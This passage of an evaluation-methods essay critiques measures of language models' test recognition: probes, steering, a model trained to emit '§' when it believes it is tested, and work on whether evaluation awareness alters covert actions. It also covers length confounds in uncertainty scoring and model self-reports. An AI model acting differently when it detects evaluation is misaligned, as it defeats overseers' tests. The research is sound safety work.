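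The judge also has problems. Heidari and colleagues did not compare its scores with human ratings, and they told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Nearly all the scores above 0 are 1s, and some of these probably have nothing to do with test recognition. In one example, the model plays a spokesman for an American football team, and a reporter asks "Are you sure?" The model reasons that the reporter is probably sceptical or "testing my confidence", and the judge gives the response a 1. But a real spokesman could think the same without believing that the interview was staged. All four examples of a 1 in the paper come from the same type of prompt, in which someone asks the model to confirm an earlier answer.

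A second version of the judge used the same model with a looser prompt and a scale from 0 to 100. In the Olmo models that had gone through further training, it scored 57% to 67% of responses above 0, compared with 3% to 6% for the first version. The two versions barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of at most .09 in any model. The researchers read 80 responses that the first version had scored 0 and the second at least 75, and only four explicitly mentioned a test. Most of the others discussed the role or the instructions in the prompt. Although the second version gave far fewer scores of 0 in these models, its correlation with the probe was still no higher than .17. Its scores mostly seem to measure attention to instructions rather than test recognition, so the low correlation is little evidence against the probe.

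### What steering adds

Heidari and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they steered four models by adding the probe's direction to their activations. The stricter judge then scored the responses. Steering Qwen3-8B towards the test side raised its average score from .03 to about 1.5. The largest increases were about .7 in Olmo3-7B and .2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was irregular and some settings produced empty responses. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero.

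The prompts were the same with and without steering, so differences between prompts cannot explain the increase. The increase is causal evidence that the direction can influence what the models write about tests, which the correlation could not provide. It does not show that the direction normally represents test recognition. Half of the prompts used to build the direction mention an evaluator or a test, so steering may simply make the models more likely to write about evaluation. Some of the vectors added in steering were also about as large as the activations themselves, far larger than the differences between ordinary prompts.

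Steering with random directions of the same size would be a useful control for how much any large disturbance raises the score. Heidari and colleagues describe such controls for classification and correlation but not for steering. Like blocking "wait", the steering experiment shows what an intervention can change, but it doesn't establish what the measure normally picks up.

### A model that marks tests with a symbol

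Donnelly and colleagues looked for a third measure by building a model organism, which is a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most statements about tests from the reasoning trace but kept the symbol in the answer. The symbol gives a label for each prompt that neither its source nor a later question can provide.

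The symbol is another proxy, so Donnelly and colleagues checked it against other evidence. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the invented family, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU, 5.0% on the harmful requests in HarmBench and 14.8% on WildChat. Adding a statement that this was a test raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%, and adding a statement that it was not a test lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset tested. But in one set of simulated office tasks, the rate was only 0.4% even with the statement that it was a test. The symbol therefore fails as a measure in at least some formats that differ from the training data.

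Comparing the symbol with the original model's statements also suggests that the statements measure more than one construct. Donnelly and colleagues separated remarks that a question looks like a test item from remarks that the user intends to test the model. Across 3,176 prompts, the symbol had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .42 with the first kind and −.09 with the second. The original model made the first kind of remark in 44.5% of its traces on a set of reasoning puzzles and the second kind in 1.5%. On HarmBench, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%. A single rate for "test awareness" combines both kinds of remark, so its meaning depends on which benchmarks the researchers used.

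One author checked the LLM judge that produced these labels by annotating 50 traces from the original model, 35 that the judge had flagged and 15 that it had not. The author and the judge agreed on 47, including all 15 unflagged traces, so the judge was right about 32 of the 35 it flagged. This is good evidence of precision (91%) but weak evidence of recall. If the judge had missed a statement in 18% of all unflagged traces, a random sample of 15 would still contain none of those traces about one time in twenty. At that rate, in a set of 1,000 traces with 100 flagged, the judge would correctly flag about 91 traces and miss about 162, finding little more than a third of the traces that contain a statement. The researchers chose the sample to test the kinds of cases the judge flags, and they do not present it as an estimate of how common the statements are.

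Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether probes built on the original model could predict the symbol. One probe used the 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues, the same source that Heidari and colleagues used. Just before the model began reasoning, this probe's AUROC was .48 on WildChat, and .49 and .44 on two sets of prompts designed to study test recognition. It reached .93 on the reasoning puzzles, but those prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of .97. A probe that responded only to format could therefore have produced this high score. The best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of .66 across the four datasets.

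Steering with the same direction worked much better than predicting with it. Steering towards the test side raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can thus change a behaviour effectively even if it predicts that behaviour poorly, which makes Heidari's combination of results less surprising. However, these results come from a single trained model, and an imperfect symbol would make even a good probe look worse.

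### Whether the statements change behaviour

Evaluators care about test recognition mainly because it might change test results. Whether it does is a separate question from whether statements measure recognition, and needs its own evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff examined it in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). According to a summary by Donnelly and colleagues, inserting or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Donnelly and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which similar edits to the reasoning changed how often models took covert actions. The effect may therefore depend on the behaviour as well as the model.

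If the finding holds for a given benchmark, a high rate of statements about being tested is not by itself a reason to discard the scores. But removing a statement from a trace does not necessarily remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, since the model still has the prompt that led to the statement. The finding is therefore evidence about the effect of saying "this is a test", but it does not establish how much recognising a test changes the answer.

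## Answer length as a hidden common cause in tests of uncertainty scores

A correlation between two unchecked measures cannot show which one is inaccurate. Tests of uncertainty scores seem to avoid this problem because they use the correctness of the model's answer as a criterion. An uncertainty score is a number meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be wrong. Researchers usually calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or from how much its answers vary when they repeat the question. They then report how well the score separates correct answers from wrong ones, usually as an AUROC.

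In tests of uncertainty scores, a program usually judges which answers are correct. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. In 61 of them a program judged correctness, most often an LLM judge or a measure of word overlap, and only 14 of the 61 checked the program against human judgements. The measure of correctness is therefore often another unvalidated proxy. If answer length influences both the uncertainty score and the program's judgement, the two will agree for reasons unrelated to correctness.

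### How length enters both measures

The simplest uncertainty score is based on sequence probability. A model assigns a probability to each token as it writes, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is below 1, so every added token lowers it. If a model gives each token a probability of .9, a 5-token answer has a probability of .59 and a 20-token answer .12. Perplexity averages over the tokens, so it would be the same for both answers.

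ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, compares the model's answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the model's answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

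Researchers count an answer as correct if its F1 reaches a threshold, often .3 or .5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of programs that detect false answers, gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A model answers in a 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and ends with the right year. Recall is 1 but precision is 1/12, so F1 is .15 and the answer counts as wrong. With a one-word reference and a threshold of .3, every answer of six or more words fails. A short wrong answer can pass, since "23 episodes" scores .50 against the reference "24 episodes".

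### Independent errors and shared errors

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how the AUROC changes when the scorer, the program that marks answers right or wrong, makes errors. Let A be the AUROC a method would get with perfect labels, t the share of answers marked right that are right, and n the share of answers marked wrong that are wrong. The measured AUROC compares a random answer marked right with a random answer marked wrong. Each mark can be correct or incorrect, so there are four kinds of pair.

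| Answer marked right is really | Answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has the lower uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | t × n | A |
| wrong | right | (1 − t) × (1 − n) | 1 − A |
| right | right | t × (1 − n) | .5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − t) × n | .5 |

The last column assumes that the scorer's errors are independent of the uncertainty score once the true status of the answer is known. Multiplying the last two columns, adding the results and simplifying gives

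measured AUROC = .5 + (t + n − 1) × (A − .5)

With t = .9 and n = .8, the AUROC's distance from .5 shrinks to 70% of its true size. A method with a true AUROC of .80 gets .71, and one with .70 gets .64. Both estimates are too low, but the better method still scores higher as long as t + n is greater than 1. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate unbiased in this case, which is true of the ranking but not of the values. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for a scorer that flips each label with probability p. Its shrinkage factor is 1 − 2p, which matches t + n − 1 when right and wrong answers are equally common.

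The assumption fails if the scorer is biased towards short answers and the method assigns them lower uncertainty. The answer marked right then tends to have lower uncertainty than the one marked wrong, even when both are actually right or both are actually wrong. The two values of .5 in the table rise, and so does the measured AUROC. This doesn't happen for a method that ignores length, so the ranking of methods can change. If the method instead assigns lower uncertainty to long answers, the same scorer makes it look worse than it is.

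Suppose a model gives four short and four long answers, and half of each are correct. One method uses length alone as its uncertainty score. A second, perfect method gives every correct answer the same low score and every wrong answer the same high score. The table shows their AUROCs, with ties counted as half.

| Labels | Length | Perfect method |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | .50 | 1.00 |
| Scorer that rejects long answers and judges short ones correctly | .83 | .83 |
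| Scorer that rejects long answers and accepts short ones | 1.00 | .50 |

The second scorer in the table marks every long answer wrong and every short one right. Its labels carry no information about which answers are correct, but length predicts them perfectly. The milder scorer mislabels only two of the eight answers, both long and correct, but those two errors make a worthless method look as good as a perfect one.

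### What happens when researchers change the scorer

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven scorers, using four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They told the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Reference answers in such datasets are often only a word or two long, so the instruction created the conditions under which ROUGE-L F1 fails. They also used token count and character count as baselines. These baselines were competitive with the established methods when the scorer measured word overlap or embedding similarity. The baselines ranked last when the scorer was an LLM judge or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts.

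To find out which scorers were most accurate, the researchers had four annotators label each of 450 answers from one of the models. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with the annotators best, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which does not depend on the length of the model's answer but can reward a model for listing several guesses. These three scorers also ranked the methods more consistently than the others, as one would expect if their remaining errors were mostly unrelated to the methods. The human labels support the choice of scorer only for short factual questions, and the annotators compared each answer with the reference without checking the facts.

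*The Illusion of Progress* found the same pattern in methods for detecting hallucinations, a term that in this literature usually means factually wrong answers. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Eigenscore and eRank use the model's internal activations. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Length-normalised entropy uses the word probabilities of the sampled answers.

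| Method | Correlation with length | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with LLM judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | – | .93 | .63 |
| eRank | .80 | .93 | .68 |
| Eigenscore | .89 | .87 | .67 |
| Perplexity | −.42 | .85 | .58 |
| Semantic entropy | .63 | .84 | .73 |
| Length-normalised entropy | −.75 | .72 | .65 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting words beats every detector, though it only narrowly beats eRank. With the judge's labels, counting words drops to fifth and semantic entropy rises from fifth to first. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of these answers, compared with the judge's 39.0%, so it rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted.

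The correlation of −.42 for perplexity shows that averaging over tokens does not remove the influence of length. The same correlation was .84 in Llama 3.1 8B, the other model in the study, so the direction of the influence can differ between models. None of the AUROCs in the study's full results is below .50, even though several detectors were close to useless, which suggests that the researchers reported whichever direction separated the answers better. If so, perplexity's .85 may mean that Mistral was more confident in the answers that ROUGE-L rejected. The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, overstates the change because it divides the fall from .852 to .584 by the lower number. Dividing by the original .852 gives 31%.

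Human labels for 200 answers support the judge over ROUGE-L. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations really were, compared with 74% for the judge. But the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so these figures do not show how often either would be wrong on a random sample.

Two further results point to length as the cause. When the prompt included five examples of very short answers, the average AUROC of length for Llama fell from .79 to .69 with ROUGE-L labels but rose slightly, from .64 to .67, with the judge's labels. The researchers also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers without adding any facts, and the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L on NQ-Open rose from .85 to .96. A repeated sentence is easy for a model to predict, so repetition may have changed the detector's scores as well as the labels. The second result therefore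 does not show how much of the rise came from ROUGE-L.

Researchers can also deliberately choose a scorer that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the scorer that suited each method best and counted how often the method then finished in the top three. Answer length went from finishing in the top three 31% of the time to 56%.

### When length really does predict errors

In *The Illusion of Progress*, answer length still has an AUROC of about .64 when an LLM judge supplies the labels. A model that starts with a mistake may add more text to support it. Wrong answers would then be longer for reasons unrelated to the scorer, and length would be partly a consequence of error as well as a confound.

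Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, shows how strong the real relation between length and error can be. He graded mathematics problems by comparing only the final number with the correct one, so solutions could not lose marks for being wordy. Length alone still predicted errors with an AUROC of .84 to .93 on a set of 500 problems, depending on the model. Hard problems probably need longer working and also produce more errors. A high AUROC for length therefore doesn't show by itself that the grader is biased.

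Even with exact grading, length can affect which responses are marked wrong. On multiple-choice questions, Althoubi counted a response as wrong if the grading program could not find one of the offered options in it. For one Gemma 3 model, such responses were longer than the rest, with a correlation of .48 between length and the lack of a readable answer. Long responses therefore lost marks for their format as well as for their errors.

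### Testing for a length effect

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, checked their own uncertainty method for dependence on length. The method looks only at the first token of the actual answer. It takes the model's 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates

confidence = 1 − H / log 100, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀₀ log p₁₀₀)

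The score is 1 if all the probability falls on one candidate, .85 if two candidates share it equally, and 0 if all 100 share it equally. Because the score uses a single token, it does not automatically fall as the answer gets longer. Across three models and two sets of 1,000 trivia questions, its average AUROC was .82, compared with .79 for a method that samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning.

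Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, so confidence and length should correlate somewhat. Gabriel and Wang therefore calculated the partial correlation between the two, holding correctness constant.

| Dataset | Model | Correlation with length | With correctness held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | −.16 | −.02 |
| PopQA | Mistral | −.13 | −.03 |
| PopQA | Qwen | −.14 | −.04 |
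| TriviaQA | Llama | −.23 | −.18 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | −.25 | −.17 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | −.11 | −.05 |

On PopQA, almost nothing remains. On TriviaQA, most of the correlation survives for Llama and Mistral, which Gabriel and Wang list as a limitation.

Length can distort the AUROC only if it is related to both the method's scores and the scorer's errors, and this check covers only the first relation. If length is the only link between the scores and the errors, the spurious correlation it creates is roughly the product of its correlations with each. Suppose the scorer's labels correlate −.3 with length once true correctness is held constant. First-token confidence on TriviaQA, which correlates −.18 with length, would then gain a spurious correlation of −.18 × −.3 = .05 with the labels, compared with .27 for a confidence score that correlated −.9 with length. A correlation of .05 is small,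 but so are some of the differences between methods. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the new method leads the one based on agreement in meaning by only .003.

The check also depends on labels from a Qwen model acting as judge. If the judge wrongly rejects long answers, controlling for its labels removes part of the relation between confidence and length, which makes the partial correlation too close to zero.

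Another approach compares answers only with others of similar length. *UMAS* (2026), which proposes an uncertainty score for systems of several cooperating models, divides questions into four groups by response length and calculates the AUROC within each. This lowered the average AUROC of length alone from .66 to .56 and that of the new score from .74 to .69. Length stays above .50 partly because answers within a group still differ in length. In the eight-answer example with the milder scorer, using only the short answers gives length an AUROC of .50 and the perfect method 1.00, which ranks the two correctly. *U-Space* (2026) reports a larger effect of controlling for length. The AUROC of length alone fell from .69, within about a point of the strongest conventional method, to .52.

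Length can explain the apparent success of a linguistic marker in the same way. Althoubi tested whether the number of hedges in a response could signal a wrong answer. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the hedge count had an AUROC of .81. The AUROC fell to .47 after he removed the part of the count that length could predict, so the count added nothing useful beyond length.

### What an LLM judge can share with a method

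Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge removes one shared cause, but the judge may share other biases with the uncertainty method. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges correctness and helps calculate the uncertainty score, its mistakes will probably appear in both. They also suggest that writing style could influence the judge when the model is asked to express its confidence in words. A judge that treats "perhaps" as a sign of error would make hedges look like a good measure of uncertainty. Judges' preference for long answers, discussed in later sections, would bias the comparison in the opposite direction from ROUGE-L.

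The judge's instructions can bring back the bias against long answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared two criteria on 900 answers labelled by people. Under the first, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. Under the second, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. The answer about *Pride and Prejudice* is a hallucination under the first criterion, because the reference "1813" does not mention Jane Austen, but not under the second. For most combinations of judge and model, switching the prompt to the second criterion improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the excess of false alarms. Longer answers make more claims that a short reference cannot support, so a judge using the first criterion would tend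 to penalise length much as ROUGE-L does.

Using an automatic scorer that agrees closely with people reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Ilia and Aziz collected human labels for four models' answers to 300 questions and compared the rankings of seven uncertainty scores under many automatic scorers. They called a scorer good if its F1 against the human labels was above .7 and bad if it was below .3. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the truly best uncertainty score had an average rank of 1.7 under the good scorers and 4.4 under the bad ones, slightly worse than the 4.0 expected from a random order.

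Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors do the most harm to the most informative scores. Part of this would happen without any shared bias, because independent errors shrink every AUROC towards .5. The highest values therefore lose the most, and the top-ranked score can only fall in rank. With 100 questions in each dataset, chance will also reorder scores that are close together. To show that a shared bias is responsible, researchers would need to find that, among answers that people gave the same label, the scorer's mistakes are related to the uncertainty score.

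Using several judges reduces random error. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately with different judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. They found that using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate. Averaging also dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

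## Word counts, self-descriptions and human ratings compared across 25 models

Researchers need other kinds of measures to detect a bias that all LLM judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides them. Contreras registered the main analyses of this single-author preprint before collecting data. The study has the structure of Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix. It compares the models' descriptions of themselves with ratings from people and from LLM judges on five traits, and for some traits it also counts words or phrases in the models' answers.

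### Five traits and four methods

Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about how language models behave. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about its own behaviour from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The 25 models, from 17 developers, each answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

Contreras then applied factor analysis to the 240 statements to group those whose answers rose and fell together. This gave five scales with 100 statements in total. After reading the statements, Contreras named the scales responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (leaving judgement to the user), boldness (originality and willingness to commit), guardedness (caution and refusal) and verbosity (unrequested additions). Contreras chose five groups instead of the 19 given by the rule in the registered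 plan because the five-group solution was more stable and easier to interpret.

To observe behaviour, Contreras gave the same models 20 everyday prompts, five times each, and collected 2,500 responses. The prompts included questions about how a crocodile differs from an alligator and how to identify pills found in a teenager's backpack. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these responses. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full set, except that none rated responses from its own developer's models. People and judges used the same five statements, one for each trait. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Contreras averaged the results into one score per model, so each correlation below uses 25 data points unless otherwise stated.

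### Which counts agree with human ratings

Contreras compared the text counts with human ratings of the matching trait. Verbosity ratings correlated .44 with word count (95% confidence interval .08 to .73) and .41 with the number of disclaimers, such as "keep in mind" and "as an AI". Contreras considers both measures validated.

The disclaimer count's correlation of .41 with rated verbosity may be due to response length, since the count is a total per response. Controlling for word count would reduce the correlation to .04 if disclaimers and word count correlated .9 across the models, but only to .32 if they correlated .3. Comparing a count with a single trait also leaves the count's discriminant validity untested. A researcher who wanted to use disclaimers as a marker of caution would have to show that they correlate more strongly with rated guardedness than with rated verbosity.

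The count of refusal phrases failed the check against human ratings, since models that used more of these phrases were rated as less guarded (r = −.42). Contreras suggests that the prompts elicited degrees of caution rather than outright refusals, so the count captured polite deflections instead. This could explain a correlation near zero but not a negative one, because a model that deflects a question is holding back, and more deflections should raise the guardedness ratings.

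The phrase list suggests another explanation. Besides "I can't" and "I must decline", it includes "emergency services", "crisis line" and advice to consult a doctor or lawyer. Several prompts invite such advice, including those about the pills, magic mushrooms as a treatment for depression, and a mother who has not answered her phone for two hours. A model that explains how to look up the code printed on a pill and then recommends calling a doctor has engaged fully with the question, yet it adds to the refusal count. The count also misses a model that holds back by giving two vague sentences.

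Length could strengthen this effect, because the refusal count is also a total per response and raters may see long answers as more engaged. Indirect evidence suggests that the refusal count and word count rise together. Models that describe themselves as guarded tend to score higher on both (r = .39 and .46), and those that describe themselves as deferential tend to score lower (r = −.45 and −.39).

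Contreras tested neither explanation. Counting referrals separately from phrases such as "I can't" would test the first, and dividing the counts by length would test the second. Chance may also have contributed, since the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −.42 with 25 models runs from about −.70 to −.03.

### Consistent answers that do not match the ratings

The questionnaire's self-report scores have an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings, even though its scales have high internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale vary together, is at least .93 for all five scales.

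| Trait | Cronbach's alpha | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings | Same, corrected for noise | Judges with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .97 | .47 | .18 | .26 | .62 |
| Deference | .97 | .31 | −.10 | −.18 | .38 |
| Boldness | .93 | .50 | .10 | .14 | .57 |
| Guardedness | .94 | .62 | −.14 | −.18 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .94 | .31 | .40 | .71 | .53 |

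The −.14 for guardedness was calculated backwards from the corrected value. The last column uses only the 300 responses that both people and judges rated. Contreras chose these responses to cover a wide range of judge scores. Using the judges' scores for all 2,500 responses, the average agreement between judges and people is .51.

Alpha rises with the number of items. The 29-item responsiveness scale would reach .91 even if its items correlated only .25 on average. Contreras also selected the statements because they varied together. Alpha was almost the same on the 15 runs not used for the selection, but those runs came from the same 25 models.

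The self-reports do badly by Campbell and Fiske's standards. Only verbosity has a sizeable correlation with the human ratings of the same trait. Different traits correlate more strongly within the questionnaire, with −.63 between responsiveness and boldness and −.64 between deference and guardedness. Contreras wrote the questionnaire's statements and situations to cover the same traits, but scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −.07.

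Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, may account for some of the internal consistency. Contreras worded about half of the original statements in reverse so that a model could not score high on a trait just by agreeing. But the factor analysis regrouped the statements, and in the final questionnaire, agreeing with any statement on the guardedness, boldness or verbosity scales raises the score, while agreeing with any on the responsiveness or deference scales lowers it.

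The responsiveness scale contains two nearly opposite statements: that the model treats instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification, and that it follows them exactly as stated. Disagreeing with either raises the score. A model could sincerely reject both, but a general tendency to disagree would have the same effect. Such a tendency would also explain the signs of the two large correlations between scales, but it cannot be the whole explanation because most of the other correlations are weak. Contreras mentions acquiescence as a limitation and cites work by Dorner and colleagues in which models endorsed both a statement and its opposite.

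The questionnaire and the raters also measured slightly different traits. Only six of the 16 guardedness statements concern refusals or requests that someone might misuse. Others concern things like being functional rather than personable. The raters judged only whether the model held back, and most of the 20 prompts also gave a model little reason to do so. On the four prompts written to test guardedness, self-report correlated at .35 with the human ratings, though the confidence interval (−.05 to .62) includes zero.

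### Correcting for unreliable measures

Random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

For verbosity, the self-report scores from two halves of the runs correlated .99, and the human ratings had an estimated reliability of .31. The square root of .99 × .31 is about .56, which is the correlation expected if the underlying traits matched perfectly. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .71. The other four correlations remain small after correction, so noisy ratings are probably not the main reason they are small.

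People's verbosity ratings correlate .44 with word count, while judges' ratings correlate .87, and Contreras concludes that people give length only moderate weight. But the human ratings are much noisier. Correcting for their reliability of .31, and treating word count as free of error, raises their correlation to .79 (.44 / √.31). People may therefore respond to length nearly as strongly as the judges do.

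A corrected correlation depends on the reliability estimate used to calculate it. If the true reliability of the verbosity ratings were .20, the corrected value would be about .90 instead of .71, and if it were .50, the corrected value would be about .57. Contreras estimated reliability by randomly splitting each model's ratings into halves. Two ratings of the same response could fall into different halves, so anything unusual about the responses sampled for a model would appear in both halves and raise the reliability estimate. People rated only 7 to 19 responses per model, and the mix of prompts differed between models. The ratings are therefore probably less reliable as measures of a model's general behaviour than the table suggests.

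The formula also cannot remove a stable bias. One proxy in the first section had a reliability of .90 but correlated only .30 with its construct, and the correction would raise that correlation only to .32. If acquiescence shapes the self-reports, it will persist across all 30 runs, and the correction will not remove it.

### What 25 models can show

Corrected correlations also still depend on which models happen to be in the sample. The confidence interval for the .40 correlation between self-reported and rated verbosity includes zero, and dividing by .56 widens it. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .40. Collecting more responses from each model would make its score more precise but would not increase the number of models. The 25 models are also not fully independent, since models from the same developer share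 training data and methods.

Much of the verbosity result comes from one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which describes itself as far less verbose than the others (3.7 standard deviations below the average) and also received the lowest human rating. The correlation calculated from Contreras's published scores for each model is .35, slightly below the reported .40, and it falls to .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the lowest correlation was .20.

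The verbosity scale has some further support. When Contreras correlated the scores separately for each prompt, the correlations averaged .22 and 13 of the 20 were positive. This makes it less likely that a few unusual prompts produced the result, but the same 25 models appear in every comparison. Self-reported verbosity correlates only .12 with the number of words a model writes. Even if the scale predicts what raters see as verbose, it may reflect something other than length, such as offers of further help, which correlate .35 with it.

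### A source shared by judges and self-descriptions

For responsiveness, self-reports and the judges' ratings may share something that human ratings lack. Self-reports correlate .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, although the judges' and human ratings correlate .59 with each other. Contreras asks whether a single common factor could produce all three correlations.

Suppose that self-report, human ratings and judges' ratings measure one factor with loadings s, h and j, none of them negative, and that their errors are independent. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their loadings:

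- self-report and people: s × h
- self-report and judges: s × j
- people and judges: h × j

Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j², which cannot be larger than s × h because j² is at most 1. The correlation between self-report and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, which is .31, or .32 with Contreras's unrounded figures. The observed correlation is .18, and fitting all three correlations exactly would require an impossible j² of about 1.7.

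However, the three correlations are only estimates. The observed value is .14 below the bound, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 below to .07 above, so a single factor is still possible. If the shortfall stayed at .14, ruling out a single factor would take roughly 60 independent models. A simpler test of whether self-report correlates more strongly with judges than with people gave p = .042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing all five traits.

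An earlier version of the analysis reached a firmer conclusion, with a correlation of .04 between self-report and human ratings and a rejection of the single factor (p = .007). But it did not reverse some items before averaging them, including 11 of the 29 on the responsiveness scale. Correcting this raised the correlation to .18, and the test of the single factor was no longer significant. The high alphas did not reveal the error because Contreras had calculated them on correctly aligned items.

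The judges' scores also need checking. In the paper's table of individual models, they correlate only about .24 with self-reported responsiveness and .10 with the human ratings, far below the reported .53 and .59. The raw data are public, so other researchers can recalculate all three correlations.

Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-reports and LLM judges' ratings, so if the two do share something, it is probably not simply style. Contreras suggests that training gives models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and that this standard shapes both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. General ability could also explain the correlation. More capable models might agree less readily with every statement, which raises their responsiveness score, and also write answers that judges like. The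 study tests neither explanation, but under either one, agreement between a questionnaire and an LLM judge would be weak evidence of how people see the model.

### The case for personality questionnaires

Other researchers have found much stronger evidence for questionnaires. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two established personality questionnaires and 11 tests of related constructs, then checked the answers for reliability and construct validity. Contreras summarises their convergent correlations as about .80 to .90 for the largest models trained to follow instructions.

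Correlations this high show that the answers of large models are orderly, and that models which differ on one questionnaire also differ on related ones. But where both measures consist of a model's answers about itself, they share a method, so Campbell and Fiske would consider their agreement closer to reliability than to validity. Contreras's scales also pass the tests that rely only on the models' answers to the statements, but run into difficulty when they are compared with anything else.

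Serapio-García and colleagues also found that when they prompted a model to take on a particular personality, the text it then wrote changed in the expected direction. Because this was an experiment, it supports a causal claim that Contreras's correlations cannot, namely that a prompt can change a model's personality scores and its writing together. It does not show that the ordinary differences between models' scores predict differences in how they write, so the two results can both be true.

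Another defence of self-reports is that earlier studies asked the wrong questions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence against self-reports comes from the Big Five, broad personality traits that predict specific behaviours only weakly even in people. To study when self-reports predict behaviour, the paper compares these traits with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which ask whether someone intends to do one particular thing. The experiments cover four tasks and 11 models, and vary whether the model answers the questions in the same conversation as the task.

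This objection applies only partly to Contreras's study, because its traits come from the behaviour of language models rather than from human personality. But the traits are still broad, and the models described themselves and answered the prompts in separate conversations. The .35 for guardedness on its own four prompts is what one would expect if closer matching helps. The corresponding figure for responsiveness is −.42, but the human ratings on its own four prompts had a reliability of about zero, so this figure is not evidence either way.

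Putting the questions and the task in one conversation would also change what a high correlation means, because the model can see its earlier answers and may act in line with them. A questionnaire that worked only under those conditions could help someone who can question a model before each task, but it would not justify ranking models by their scores.

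## Judge ratings that follow general response quality

In Contreras's study, LLM judges' ratings agreed with human ratings much more closely than the models' self-descriptions did. Results like this encourage researchers to use judges' scores to measure traits such as empathy, honesty or wisdom. But a judge may give an answer a higher empathy score because it is longer, better formatted or better overall, and human ratings can rise for the same reasons. The judge and the human raters would then agree even though neither had measured empathy specifically.

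### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone influences the rater's judgments of specific traits. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty in the first section probably show this effect.

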